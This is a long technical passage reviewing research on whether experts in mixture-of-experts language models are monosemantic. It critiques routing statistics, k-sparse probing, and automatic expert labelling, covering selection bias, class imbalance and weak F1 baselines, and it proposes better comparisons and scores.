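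The expert for role-playing games probably processes mostly other text, although Herbst and colleagues call it remarkable that an entire expert is dedicated to the topic. An average OLMoE expert processes 12.5 per cent of all tokens, and even an expert with a tenth of that load would process 1.25 per cent. Text about role-playing games is surely a smaller part of a general corpus than that.

An expert with a score of 0.417 could also be doing a good deal of other work. It would get about this score if 62 per cent of the tokens it promotes came from clusters that the rest of the layer never promotes, and the other 38 per cent followed the layer's usual mix of clusters. For the LaTeX expert, the same calculation gives 55 and 45 per cent. Many other distributions would also produce these scores, so the score alone is not enough to identify an expert's distribution.

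### Domain, token or task

Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. In 2024, Mixtral's developers looked for specialisation by topic and did "not observe obvious patterns in the assignment of experts" (quoted in *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). The OpenMoE project reported the same year that routing depends mostly on token identity, while OLMoE's developers found that some experts are used more for certain domains. Herbst and colleagues instead propose that experts specialise in tasks. For example, the LaTeX expert works in one domain, but "closes brackets" describes it better than "mathematics" does.

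Recent studies have weakened the token account. A router multiplies the input vector by a fixed matrix, so Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, could split the vector exactly into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that cannot. In six MoE models, most of the information about the token's identity, language and position was in the part that cannot affect the scores. More of this information reached the router in the first and last layers than in the middle ones, so studies of different layers could get different answers.

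*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives the example of the token "bank", for which 86 per cent of the experts differ between a river context and a financial one. Attributing this to meaning would require the same figure for two sentences about rivers, since routing may vary a lot between any two sentences.

A text's domain affects routing, but less exclusively than the word "specialist" suggests. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each domain, they identified the neurons that contributed most, then the experts that held a disproportionate share of the neurons particular to that domain. On new text, these experts' combined share of routing was 3.7 to 26 percentage points higher for their own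 domain than for the others, depending on the model (13.5 points in OLMoE).

OLMoE has no domain experts by Monet's twofold rule but clear domain preferences by Zhou and colleagues' measure. These results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues looked for any reliable excess across groups of experts, whereas Monet's rule requires a large excess in a single expert. Code and Chinese also differ from each other much more than physics and engineering do. Token identity explained some of the overlap between domains, but most of the domain effect remained when they compared only tokens that occur in every domain. They conclude that experts serve several domains and receive more text from the domains whose neurons they hold in unusually large numbers.

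*RouterInterp* has the most direct evidence on whether one domain is enough to describe an expert. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects each expert. They then used a language model to describe each feature briefly, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert served one coherent domain, they argue, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. Each expert's features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

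Predicting exactly one cluster is too strict, since a medical expert could have features for anatomy, drugs and hospitals in three different clusters. But 20 features assigned at random would occupy about 16.6 clusters, so the real experts are closer to random than to a single theme. Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons training might produce such mixtures. The first is that concepts that rarely occur together can share an expert without much interference. The second is that developers usually penalise uneven use of experts during training, so if a batch of text covers few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to avoid the penalty.

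*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) goes further and describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use whatever the domain.

Much of the dispute comes from the choice of categories. Subject and token are correlated, so a study will find some preference for whichever one it uses to sort text. The label "closes brackets in LaTeX" describes an expert by domain, token and task at once. Monosemanticity depends less on which kind of category fits best than on how many unrelated categories it takes to describe an expert, and the evidence from standard MoE models points to several.

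### Specialised experts that are not monosemantic

The divergence score does not measure how many concepts an expert handles. Suppose the bee cluster and the graphics cluster each supply 0.1 per cent of a layer's tokens. An expert that processes only bee tokens scores 0.99, and so does an expert that processes equal numbers of bee and graphics tokens and nothing else, even though the two concepts are unrelated.

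The twofold rule can also miss monosemantic experts. The date expert imagined earlier could easily fail it, because every domain contains dates. Monet's 31 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of experts that are monosemantic.

Similarly, Lasy and colleagues point out that studies linking experts to a language or a behaviour show that an expert takes part in processing Spanish, for example, but not that this is all it does.

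Even in models designed to be interpretable, groups of experts can specialise without each expert being monosemantic. *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on the forum LessWrong, describes small models that build on Monet. Their tiny experts are grouped into pools, and the router chooses among both pools and experts. Without any domain labels in training, different pools came to handle code, biomedical text and academic citations. However, the report says the design has not yet achieved monosemantic units, and notes that knowing what an expert "tends to fire on" is not the same as knowing what it computes.

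A commenter on the report raised a further problem with any statistic that treats experts one at a time. Two experts could stand for "dog" when only the first is active, "cat" when only the second is, and "bird" when both are. The author proposed checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than their separate frequencies predict. That test would flag some pairs wrongly, since an expert for months and an expert for years would often be active together even if each were perfectly monosemantic. A better test would check whether the pair does something on shared tokens that the two experts' separate roles don't explain, but routing statistics contain no information about that.

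## Measuring how cleanly neurons inside experts represent concepts

Routing statistics cover only which tokens reach an expert. To learn how the expert represents those tokens, researchers have to examine its neurons. They have done this in toy networks, whose concepts they chose themselves, and in full-sized language models, where they have to guess which concepts to look for.

### Toy models with known features

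In the networks that Chaudhari and colleagues trained, an input x is a list of n numbers, one for each artificial feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The router selects N_A experts. Each selected expert e compresses the input into m numbers, h = W^e x, and then tries to rebuild the full list from them:

x̂ = ReLU((W^e)ᵀ h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared errors in the rebuilt list, giving more weight to errors on important features. Column i of W^e is the direction that expert e uses for feature i. The expert represents the feature if the column's length is near 1 and does not represent it if the length is near 0.

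To compare whole networks, Chaudhari and colleagues count features per dimension:

(1/N_A) Σ p_e ‖W^e‖² / m

Here ‖W^e‖² is the sum of the squared column lengths, which is roughly the number of features the expert represents. An expert that represents three features in two dimensions has 1.5 features per dimension, and any value above 1 means superposition.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe p_e both as the probability that the router uses expert e and as the expert's average routing weight. The probabilities add up to N_A, which makes the formula an ordinary average over experts. Average routing weights add up to 1, so using them divides that average by N_A once more. The versions with 4, 10 and 20 experts had one, two and five active experts, respectively. If p_e is the average routing weight, this extra division would cut the figure for the largest version to a fifth, and could account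 for much of the reported fall in superposition.

Their definition of specialisation has two conditions. An expert must represent certain features with relatively little superposition, and it must "occupy" them, meaning that the router sends it any input in which only that feature is present. To test whether experts that meet one condition also meet the other, they chose the router's starting weights. When the weights assigned one feature to each of four experts, each expert learned to represent only that feature, and did so cleanly. When the weights assigned five features to each expert in order of importance to the task, the first expert, which had the most important features, represented four of its five cleanly, and the other three experts represented none of theirs cleanly.

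Chaudhari and colleagues also recorded how often the router used each expert in the batches of 1,000 from the earlier prevalence example. With ordinary starting weights, an expert with exactly one clean feature processed 9.6 per cent of all inputs on average. It processed 67 per cent of the inputs that contained only that feature, but just 18 per cent of those that contained it along with others, so one clean feature inside an expert is a poor guide to when the router will use that expert.

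Results also varied between training runs. In the smallest networks, when S was between roughly 0.5 and 0.7, experts sometimes represented a feature cleanly, sometimes put it in superposition and sometimes ignored it, with a similar loss of accuracy. A prevalence measured in one trained network might not hold for a second network with the same design.

A toy model can show that a mechanism is possible. Chaudhari and colleagues describe an MoE network with no superposition, which has a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. This network is only a proof of principle, because it would need 161,700 experts for 100 features that occur three at a time.

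The toy model cannot establish which pressures dominate in a language model. Lasy and colleagues describe an incentive to put concepts in the same expert if they rarely occur together. The toy data lacks this incentive because no pair of features occurs together less often than chance. The toy experiments also measure superposition rather than single neurons, so evidence about neurons has to come from a different method.

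### How k-sparse probing works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict, from a model's internal values, whether a token is an instance of some concept. A large probe can combine thousands of neurons, so its success reveals little about any one of them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited the probe to k neurons and used it on seven dense models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the version that Herbst and colleagues later applied to experts, the procedure is as follows:

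1. Choose a yes-or-no concept, such as "this token is in the numerator of a LaTeX fraction", and collect tokens that are instances of it (positives) and tokens that are not (negatives).
2. Run the model and record the value h_j of every neuron j on every token.
3. For each neuron, compute the difference between its average on positives and its average on negatives, a_j = |mean(h_j on positives) − mean(h_j on negatives)|.
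4. Keep the k neurons with the largest a_j and train a linear classifier on their values.
5. Test the classifier on tokens that it did not see in training.
6. Repeat with other values of k.

The test score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the classifier's yes answers that are right) and recall R (the share of positives that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a probe scores 0.93 with 64 neurons. If it still scores 0.91 with one, that neuron carries nearly all the information the larger probe used. If it drops to 0.60, the information must be spread over several neurons, but that doesn't always mean superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, and a probe for "athlete" would need several of them even if each represented only one sport. They also point out that a larger model may split a broad concept such as "all capitals" into separate neurons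 for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. The single-neuron score (k = 1) can therefore fall as neurons become more specific.

The opposite mistake is more important here, because a neuron can get an excellent score at k = 1 and still be polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", and for each one they found many neurons that separated the compound almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words. On a wider range of text, these neurons were also active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases that the probe's test data hadn't contained.

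Balanced test data can hide how often a neuron responds to things other than the concept. A neuron that is active on 98 per cent of positives and 2 per cent of negatives has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.98 when there are equal numbers of each. In ordinary text, the concept might account for only one token in 1,000. Over a million tokens, the neuron would then be active on 980 positives and 19,980 negatives, so under 5 per cent of its activations would be on the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case, a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. Less than half of its activity came from those titles, and the rest came from section titles. Whether that neuron is monosemantic depends on whether "titles" counts as one concept.

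They did find neurons that appeared truly monosemantic, including one for French text. But that neuron was also active on French names in other languages, and ruling out any other very rare use would mean searching billions of tokens. They judged that "conclusive statements about monosemanticity remain methodologically out of reach".

### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE models with six dense ones. They used 58 concepts, made up of 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of program code and 10 surface properties of text, such as "contains a digit". For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive. They trained probes with k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest. They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the MoE models, using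 only the tokens the router sent to each expert. For each concept they reported the best score anywhere in the model.

The MoE models scored higher than the dense models on nearly every concept. The gap was widest at k = 1, where the best experts often scored close to perfect, and it narrowed as k increased. The dense models still had some success, since the averages on the published charts start at roughly 0.8.

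Herbst and colleagues found that OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developer. Both have about seven billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about one billion per token, while OLMo-7B uses all of them. This comparison addresses the objection that MoE models have more total parameters than dense models with the same computation per token.

Herbst and colleagues also grouped the MoE models by routing sparsity. Scores were highest where the router selects about 6 per cent of the experts and lowest for Mixtral, where it selects 25 per cent. In the April 2026 preprint, they called polysemanticity "a direct function of the routing sparsity", but in the conference proceedings they called the relationship "systematic". The milder wording is right, because six models from six developers differ in much besides their routing. Mixtral is the only one at 25 per cent and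 also the only one they ran at reduced, 8-bit precision.

### The best of a thousand experts

Herbst and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on interpretability, and they chose the best component to rule out the possibility that a poor result came from looking in the wrong layer. But the search covers many more components in an MoE model. OLMo-7B's score for each concept is the best of 32, one for each layer, while OLMoE's is the best of 1,024, because it has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers.

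The largest of many varying numbers tends to be far above their average. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the largest of 32 is expected to be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2. Suppose the components of both models have an average F1 of 0.80 for some concept, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of OLMo-7B's 32 layers would then score about 0.90 and the best of OLMoE's 1,024 experts about 0.96, although the typical component is equally good in both models.

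Some of the variation between experts is also measurement error. The router sends each OLMoE expert one token in eight on average, or about 625 of the 5,000 tokens for a concept. About 156 of these are in the test set, compared with 1,250 for an OLMo-7B layer. In the models with sparser routing, each expert has even fewer test tokens, and there are more experts to search. The table gives the highest score expected by chance if every component in every model had a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The calculation assumes that F1 equals accuracy, which holds on balanced data if both kinds of error are equally common, and that the errors of different components are independent.

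| Model | Share of experts active | Components searched | Test tokens per component | Best score by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 1,250 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 | 0.86 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | 78 | 0.95 |

So chance alone would put OLMoE ahead of the dense model and produce a trend with routing sparsity in the same direction as the one Herbst and colleagues report. The other three MoE models fit the pattern, with about 770 experts in gpt-oss-20b, 1,800 in ERNIE-4.5 and 3,100 in GLM-4.7-Flash.

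The calculation shows what the design would produce if there were no real difference, but it doesn't prove there was none. The real bias may be smaller, because true scores near 1 leave less room for chance to raise them, and the errors of different layers on the same tokens are surely correlated.

It could also be larger, because experts don't all receive the same number of tokens. An expert that receives only 20 of the tokens for a concept has five in its test set, and a probe that is right 80 per cent of the time will get all five right about a third of the time. A search for the highest score will favour such experts unless the researchers require a minimum number of tokens. The paper's description of its method mentions neither a minimum nor separate data for choosing the best expert, so the same tokens appear to have been used to choose that expert and to calculate its reported score.

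### Class balance after routing

Herbst and colleagues balanced positives and negatives before removing the tokens that the router had not sent to the expert, and this removal can upset the balance. Suppose an expert receives mostly punctuation, and 90 per cent of the tokens left for the concept "punctuation" are positive. A classifier that ignores the neurons and always answers yes has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 · 0.9 / 1.9, or 0.95.

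| Positives among the expert's tokens | F1 for always answering yes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.97 |

In a dense model, the share of positives stays at 50 per cent, so an uninformative neuron gets an F1 of at most 0.67 this way. In an MoE model, searching a thousand experts for the best F1 will tend to find those with a higher share of positives, and an uninformative neuron in one of them can outscore a good neuron in the dense model.

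The filter also makes high recall easier to reach. Suppose an expert receives 100 of the 2,500 verbs in the sample and one of its neurons is active on all 100. The neuron's recall is 1, although it is active on only 4 per cent of the verbs. A neuron in a dense model would need to be active on all 2,500 for the same recall. The other 2,400 verbs may be split among dozens of neurons in other experts, in which case the concept is more spread out than in the dense model, yet the first neuron's recall is still 1.

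There is a case for counting the router's contribution, because a neuron inside an expert runs only on the tokens that the expert receives. If those are all punctuation, the neuron is in practice active only on punctuation. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, and they chose the filtered data to measure what the expert represents on the tokens it receives. But the score then mixes the router's selectivity with the neuron's. It cannot support the claim that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic, because an expert full of constantly active neurons would score just as well.

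### Repairing the comparison

Most of these problems have inexpensive remedies, since the costly part of the work, running the models and recording the neurons, needs no change.

A third set of tokens would prevent luck in the search from inflating the score. Researchers would train the probes on one set, choose the best expert on another and report its score on the third. In the example where every component is right 80 per cent of the time, all four models would then score about 0.80.

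When components differ in true quality, searching more of them gives an advantage even on fresh data, so the number of candidates has to be equal. One could repeatedly draw 32 OLMoE experts at random and take the best score among them for each concept, but this would favour the dense model because an OLMo-7B layer has 11,008 neurons and an OLMoE expert has 1,024. A fairer comparison would cut each dense layer at random into blocks of 1,024 neurons, test each block on a random eighth of the tokens, and use equal numbers of blocks and experts.

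After routing, researchers can discard surplus tokens so that each expert has as many positives as negatives. They can also replace F1 with the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, which is 0.5 for a classifier that labels every token positive.

Shuffling the labels would give a single null baseline for the whole search. Within each expert, one randomly reassigns the yes and no labels among tokens, keeping the number of each, and repeats the search. If the best score with shuffled labels is still 0.95, a real score of 0.97 is weak evidence that a neuron represents the concept cleanly. Gurnee and colleagues, who also reported the best layer for each concept, included random baselines in their full results. Herbst and colleagues describe a random baseline for their routing scores but not for their probes.

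Finally, reporting the scores of all experts would be more informative than reporting only the best one. A chart in the paper's appendix partly does this by counting, for each concept and layer, the experts whose F1 is at least 95 per cent of the best expert's. But if the best score is 0.98, the cut-off is 0.93, and an expert whose tokens are 90 per cent positive can pass it without containing any informative neurons. The chart would be valuable if it were repeated with balanced tokens.

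### Concept coverage and unit coverage

Even with every repair in place, the study by Herbst and colleagues would measure concept coverage, the share of concepts that some neuron in the model represents cleanly. Prevalence is instead about unit coverage, the share of neurons or experts that are each accounted for by a single concept. Herbst and colleagues move from the first to the second in their summary for general readers, where they write that individual units inside MoE models "tend to respond to one concept at a time".

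OLMoE has 1,024 experts with 1,024 neurons each, or 1,048,576 neurons in total. A perfect score on all 58 concepts at k = 1 requires at most 58 clean neurons, about one in 18,000. Fewer could be enough because the concepts overlap. For example, a neuron that is active on capitalised tokens could do well on three of them, "contains a capital", "starts with a capital" and "all capitals". The remaining million neurons could each respond to a dozen unrelated things without changing the result.

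The gap is at least as wide for whole experts. If each of the 58 concepts had its best neuron in a different expert, those experts would make up 5.7 per cent of OLMoE's experts, and each might still contain 1,023 other neurons with other roles. If one expert held the clean neurons for all 58 concepts, concept coverage would be perfect, but that expert would be far from monosemantic because it would handle concepts as varied as verbs, fractions, code comments and digits.

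Low probe scores would not prove that neurons represent concepts poorly, either. One of the Qwen experts that Herbst and colleagues describe responds to the administrative geography of Iran. A neuron that responded only to Iranian provinces would score low on all 58 probes, because none of them tests for a closely related concept.

To measure unit coverage, the search has to start from a unit and look for its concept. In 2023, a reader of the LessWrong post on *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggested picking a neuron at random, looking at its activity across the entire corpus, and working out whether it is monosemantic and, if so, for what. The same design works for experts. It requires a way to propose a concept for each unit without a fixed list, and researchers now usually have a language model write a label for each one.

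## Labelling every expert automatically and scoring the labels

In automatic labelling, a language model reads texts on which an expert is active and writes a label for that expert. A language model then tests the label on other texts. This takes so little human work that researchers can score every expert in a layer, not just a few they choose to display.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, then used the explanation alone to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3 per cent) had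 an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) labelled the features of sparse autoencoders and greatly reduced the compute needed to score the labels. In their "detection" test, a model uses a feature's label to predict which texts in a set activate the feature. Herbst and colleagues adapted this kind of test to whole experts.

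### The procedure for experts

1. Herbst and colleagues took a random run of 32 tokens from each document in a large public corpus until they had two million tokens, which makes 62,500 short texts.
2. For each token that the router sent to an expert, they multiplied the routing weight by the length of the expert's output vector, g_i(x)‖E_i(x)‖. A text's rank for that expert depends on its single highest token. They kept the 40 highest-ranked texts.
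3. They gave 20 of these texts, chosen at random, to an explainer model. It saw which tokens the expert had processed, which of them had the highest values, and which next tokens the expert promoted there. It then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words.
4. They gave the label to a scorer model with 20 new texts. Ten were positives, from the expert's own top 40, and ten were negatives, from the top texts of other experts in the same layer. The scorer answered yes or no for each text, depending on whether the highlighted tokens fitted the label.
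5. They calculated F1 from the 20 answers.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview was both explainer and scorer. The ranking in step 2 is better than Monet's ranking by routing weight because it accounts for how much the expert adds to the layer's output. But the scorer's input did not show which tokens the expert promoted, so F1 measures how well a label describes when the expert is active, not what the expert does.

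### Nearly every expert in 14 layers

| Model | Layers labelled | Experts in those layers | Share of the model's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 16 | 512 | 50% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 3 of 28 | 192 | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 48 | 384 | 6% |

(The ERNIE figures leave out its shared experts, which process every token.)

Herbst and colleagues report that most experts had an F1 above 0.8 and that very few failed. Qwen had the highest average and often scored above 0.9. They conclude that experts act as coherent units that can be described briefly.

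The labelling covers nearly every expert in the 14 layers. The published list of labels omits three OLMoE experts but includes all the others in that model's eight layers, whether or not they look interpretable. It therefore avoids the selection of experts that made the Monet display useless for estimating prevalence. The layers might still be unrepresentative of the rest of each model, and the choice of texts can distort the scores.

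Herbst and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead to its sparser routing, but three models are too few to establish this. The ranking of the models by sparsity is also less clear than they suggest. They contrast Qwen with "denser" models such as ERNIE, but ERNIE activates only about 9 per cent of its experts, compared with 12.5 per cent in OLMoE.

A correlation of 0.8 across the tokens of a text is also much harder to reach than an F1 of 0.8 on 20 yes-or-no questions, so comparing these results with those for GPT-2 doesn't show that experts are hundreds of times more likely than neurons to have a good label.

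### Forty texts out of 62,500

An average OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, or 250,000 of the two million. Its top 40 texts contain only 1,280 tokens. Even if the router sent all of them to the expert, labelling and scoring together would cover about 0.5 per cent of the tokens it processes. The ten positives contain at most 320 tokens, or 0.13 per cent.

The expert for role-playing games described earlier received an F1 of 0.82. It probably processes other text too, but that text could hardly lower the score unless it appeared in the top 40.

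The 1,280 tokens in the top texts seem unlikely to supply half of an average expert's total output, even though the expert changes the output most there. For them to do so, the expert's outputs on those tokens would have to be about 194 times as large as its outputs on other tokens. In two sample texts that Herbst and colleagues print, the expert's fifth most active token has about 30 per cent of the top token's value.

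Paulo and colleagues measured how well labels fit features at lower levels of activity. They took more than 500 features and scored each label on 100 texts in which the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its activity range, and on 100 texts in which it was inactive. Labels based only on top examples were good at rejecting inactive texts but missed many of the active ones, especially where activity was low. Labels based on the whole range also did worse at low activity, but the drop was smaller. Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring on the top texts alone would have hidden the problem.

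The problem could be worse for experts. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a feature is active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, so even its weaker activity might concern a narrow subject. An OLMoE expert is active on 250,000 tokens, which could cover a wider range of subjects.

### What an F1 of 0.8 means

As with the probes, answering yes every time gives an F1 of 0.67 when half of the texts are positives. Scores therefore have to be well above 0.67 to mean much, and several quite different results can produce a score of 0.8:

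| Expert's own texts accepted | Other experts' texts accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.67 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.80 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.80 |
| 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |

So a label can score 0.8 even if it fits half of the texts that belong to other experts. This matters most in OLMoE's layer 1, where more than half of the labels mention proper nouns or proper names. Two consecutive experts there have labels too similar to tell the experts apart: "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, specialized terminology, or technical abbreviations" and "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, technical terms, and complex identifiers".

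Twenty texts are also too few for a precise score. If the scorer accepts nine of an expert's ten texts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run acceptance rate goes from about 56 to almost 100 per cent. A label that fits 80 per cent of an expert's top texts and 20 per cent of the other experts' top texts would have an F1 of 0.8 on a very large sample. On 20 texts, it would score 0.9 or more about 17 per cent of the time, and 0.7 or less about 16 per cent of the time. A worse label, which fits 70 per cent of the expert's top texts and 30 per cent of the others', would still reach 0.8 a fifth of the time.

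These random errors mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of experts, but not in the share of experts above a threshold, so an estimate of prevalence has to correct for them.

### Five published failures

Herbst and colleagues reread the texts of five experts with unusually low scores. A low score could mean that the expert has several unrelated functions or that the explainer described its single function badly.

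| Expert | F1 | Label, in brief | What Herbst and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 2 | 0.38 | Suffixes in proper nouns, brands and technical terms | Active on whatever follows openings such as "up", "off" and "we", as in "upholstered" and "Wehrmacht" |
| OLMoE, layer 11, expert 5 | 0.46 | Second half of common abbreviations | Completes "i.e.", but also "jungle", "Answers", file paths and web addresses |
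| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 10 | 0.18 | Verbs of achievement after modal verbs, adverbs and infinitives | Active before action verbs in general, such as "pull" and "call" |
| Qwen, layer 24, expert 76 | 0.30 | Connectors in philosophical, legal or logical propositions | Active in explanations and general truths on any subject |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 54 | 0.18 | Explanations after "this" or "that" | Active in similar explanations without those pronouns |

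The last three look like bad labels on fairly coherent experts. In each case, the explainer wrote a label that required a feature only some of its 20 examples shared. For the OLMoE and Qwen experts, it relied too heavily on a few striking examples, such as those with the word "defeat" or a mention of Murphy's Law. Twelve of the ERNIE expert's examples had "this" or "that" as their subject, so the label required such a pronoun, and the scorer then rejected nine of the ten positives. Counting these experts as polysemantic because of their low scores would underestimate the prevalence of monosemantic experts.

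The layer-11 expert is more likely to have several functions. The abbreviation "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 examples, and the rest had little to do with abbreviations. "Completes a string from its first few characters" would cover them all, but it might also describe many other experts. The layer-1 expert is hard to classify too. Its rule is simple, but "up", "off" and "we" have nothing obvious in common. Herbst and colleagues blame the explainer in both cases. They could check this by having the scorer test their corrected descriptions on new texts. The texts should be new because they wrote those descriptions after seeing where the old labels had failed.

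Rereading the labels with the lowest scores cannot uncover one that is too broad, because a label that fits all ten of an expert's own texts has an F1 of at least 0.67, however many negatives it also fits. All five failures scored below that, and at least four of them fit fewer than half of the expert's own texts. Polysemantic experts that are wrongly counted as monosemantic, which would inflate the estimated share of monosemantic experts, are more likely to be among the high scores.

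### High scores for mixed experts

Another OLMoE expert shows that a high score does not guarantee a correct label. The explainer described expert 60 in layer 9 as handling names of people and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, and the label scored 0.88. After studying the expert more closely, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it detects letter patterns such as "iy", "az" and "awa". These are common in such names, but the expert is also active on the "uru" in GuruFocus.com. The label described most of the top texts correctly but missed the letter patterns they shared.

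A polysemantic expert can score well in two ways. Suppose 40 per cent of an expert's top texts are Python code, 30 per cent are contracts and 30 per cent are about chess. The explainer could choose any of these labels:

| Label | Own texts accepted | Other experts' texts accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Python code" | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.57 |
| "Specialised technical language" | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.83 |
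| "Python code, contracts or chess" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.00 |

The only label that names a single concept gets the lowest score. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) makes the same objection to labels for sparse autoencoders. A feature that encodes five unrelated concepts can score as well as a feature that encodes one, if its label lists all five. The paper concludes that high label scores alone cannot support a claim of monosemanticity.

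The 12-word limit rules out long lists but allows short ones. One ERNIE label combines the preposition "for" with digits in mathematical expressions, and another combines algebraic variables with Japanese honorifics. An OLMoE label covers mathematical symbols, slashes and the prefix "inter". Others are extremely broad, such as "General functional and technical vocabulary across diverse semantic domains and contexts". The instructions may encourage this, because they require the explainer to give one hypothesis and find the common thread across all the examples, without the option of saying that there is none.

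A list in a label isn't always a sign of polysemanticity, since a label that mentions commas, full stops and semicolons could be shortened to "punctuation". But enough of the labels contain odd combinations to show that even an accurate label doesn't settle whether an expert serves one concept.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in label scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 neurons were active on all the texts that referred to the concept in GPT-4's explanation, and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checked whether 18 metrics give a lower score when a description leaves out part of what a unit responds to, and when it adds something the unit ignores. A useful metric should do both. Metrics that use only the inputs that most activate a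 unit failed at least one check, as did metrics that mix those inputs with random ones.

The F1 score used for experts is probably poor at detecting wrong topics added to a label. Suppose an explainer adds a wrong topic to an otherwise perfect label, and 1 per cent of the other experts' top texts are about that topic. The probability that none of the ten negatives is about it is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, so the mistake would usually not lower the score.

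### Scores from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether features need to come from a trained model to get high label scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of dense language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of these models. One version had the model's parameters from before training. The other two had random numbers in place of the trained parameters, but one kept the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

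They also needed a version with nothing to find, so they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. Even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

Heap and colleagues then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model label them, and measured how well the labels predicted which tokens the features were active on. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with random token vectors scored close to chance. The smallest randomised models scored noticeably lower than their trained versions.

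This is probably because a random network still processes the same word similarly each time. Many features in the randomised models were active on only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The label scores did not reflect this difference.

The labels could still be right despite this result, because a unit that is active on a single word is monosemantic whether or not training made it so. But the result makes a high average score poor evidence that training or sparse routing produced monosemantic units, which is what Herbst and colleagues infer from their scores. They cite Heap and colleagues as evidence of a limitation of sparse autoencoders but don't describe an untrained control for their own labels.

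Experts may be less prone to the problem. A sparse autoencoder is trained to find rarely active features even when the network it is applied to is random, whereas the experts in an untrained MoE model have had no training at all. Their top texts could therefore be too varied for any short label to fit. Heap and colleagues also tested only one family of models. To find out how high untrained experts score, someone would have to run the control on them.

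### A better score

A score for monosemanticity should reflect an expert's full range of activity, not only the texts on which it is most active. Researchers can draw 200 of the expert's tokens at random, 20 from each tenth of its activity range, and use half for writing descriptions and half for scoring. Judging one token at a time, in context, also avoids a problem with judging whole texts, which is that the router sends each OLMoE expert an average of four tokens out of every 32. Tokens on which the expert has almost no effect should perhaps count for less, so it would help to also calculate a score that weights each token by the size of the expert's output.

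Paulo and colleagues found that sampling from the whole range can produce labels that are too broad. The score therefore has to penalise breadth. Let c be the share of the expert's sampled tokens that fit a description d, and let b be the share that fit among tokens that the router sent only to other experts. The expert's score is the largest difference that any description of a single concept achieves:

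m(e) = max over d of (c − b)

A description that fits everything has c = b = 1 and scores 0, not 0.67. If the invented expert's other tokens have the same mix of subjects as its top texts, "Python code" scores 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 and "specialised technical language" scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The description that lists all three subjects is not allowed, so the expert scores 0.6. An expert with 90 per cent of its tokens from dates, and no dates among the other tokens, would score 0.9.

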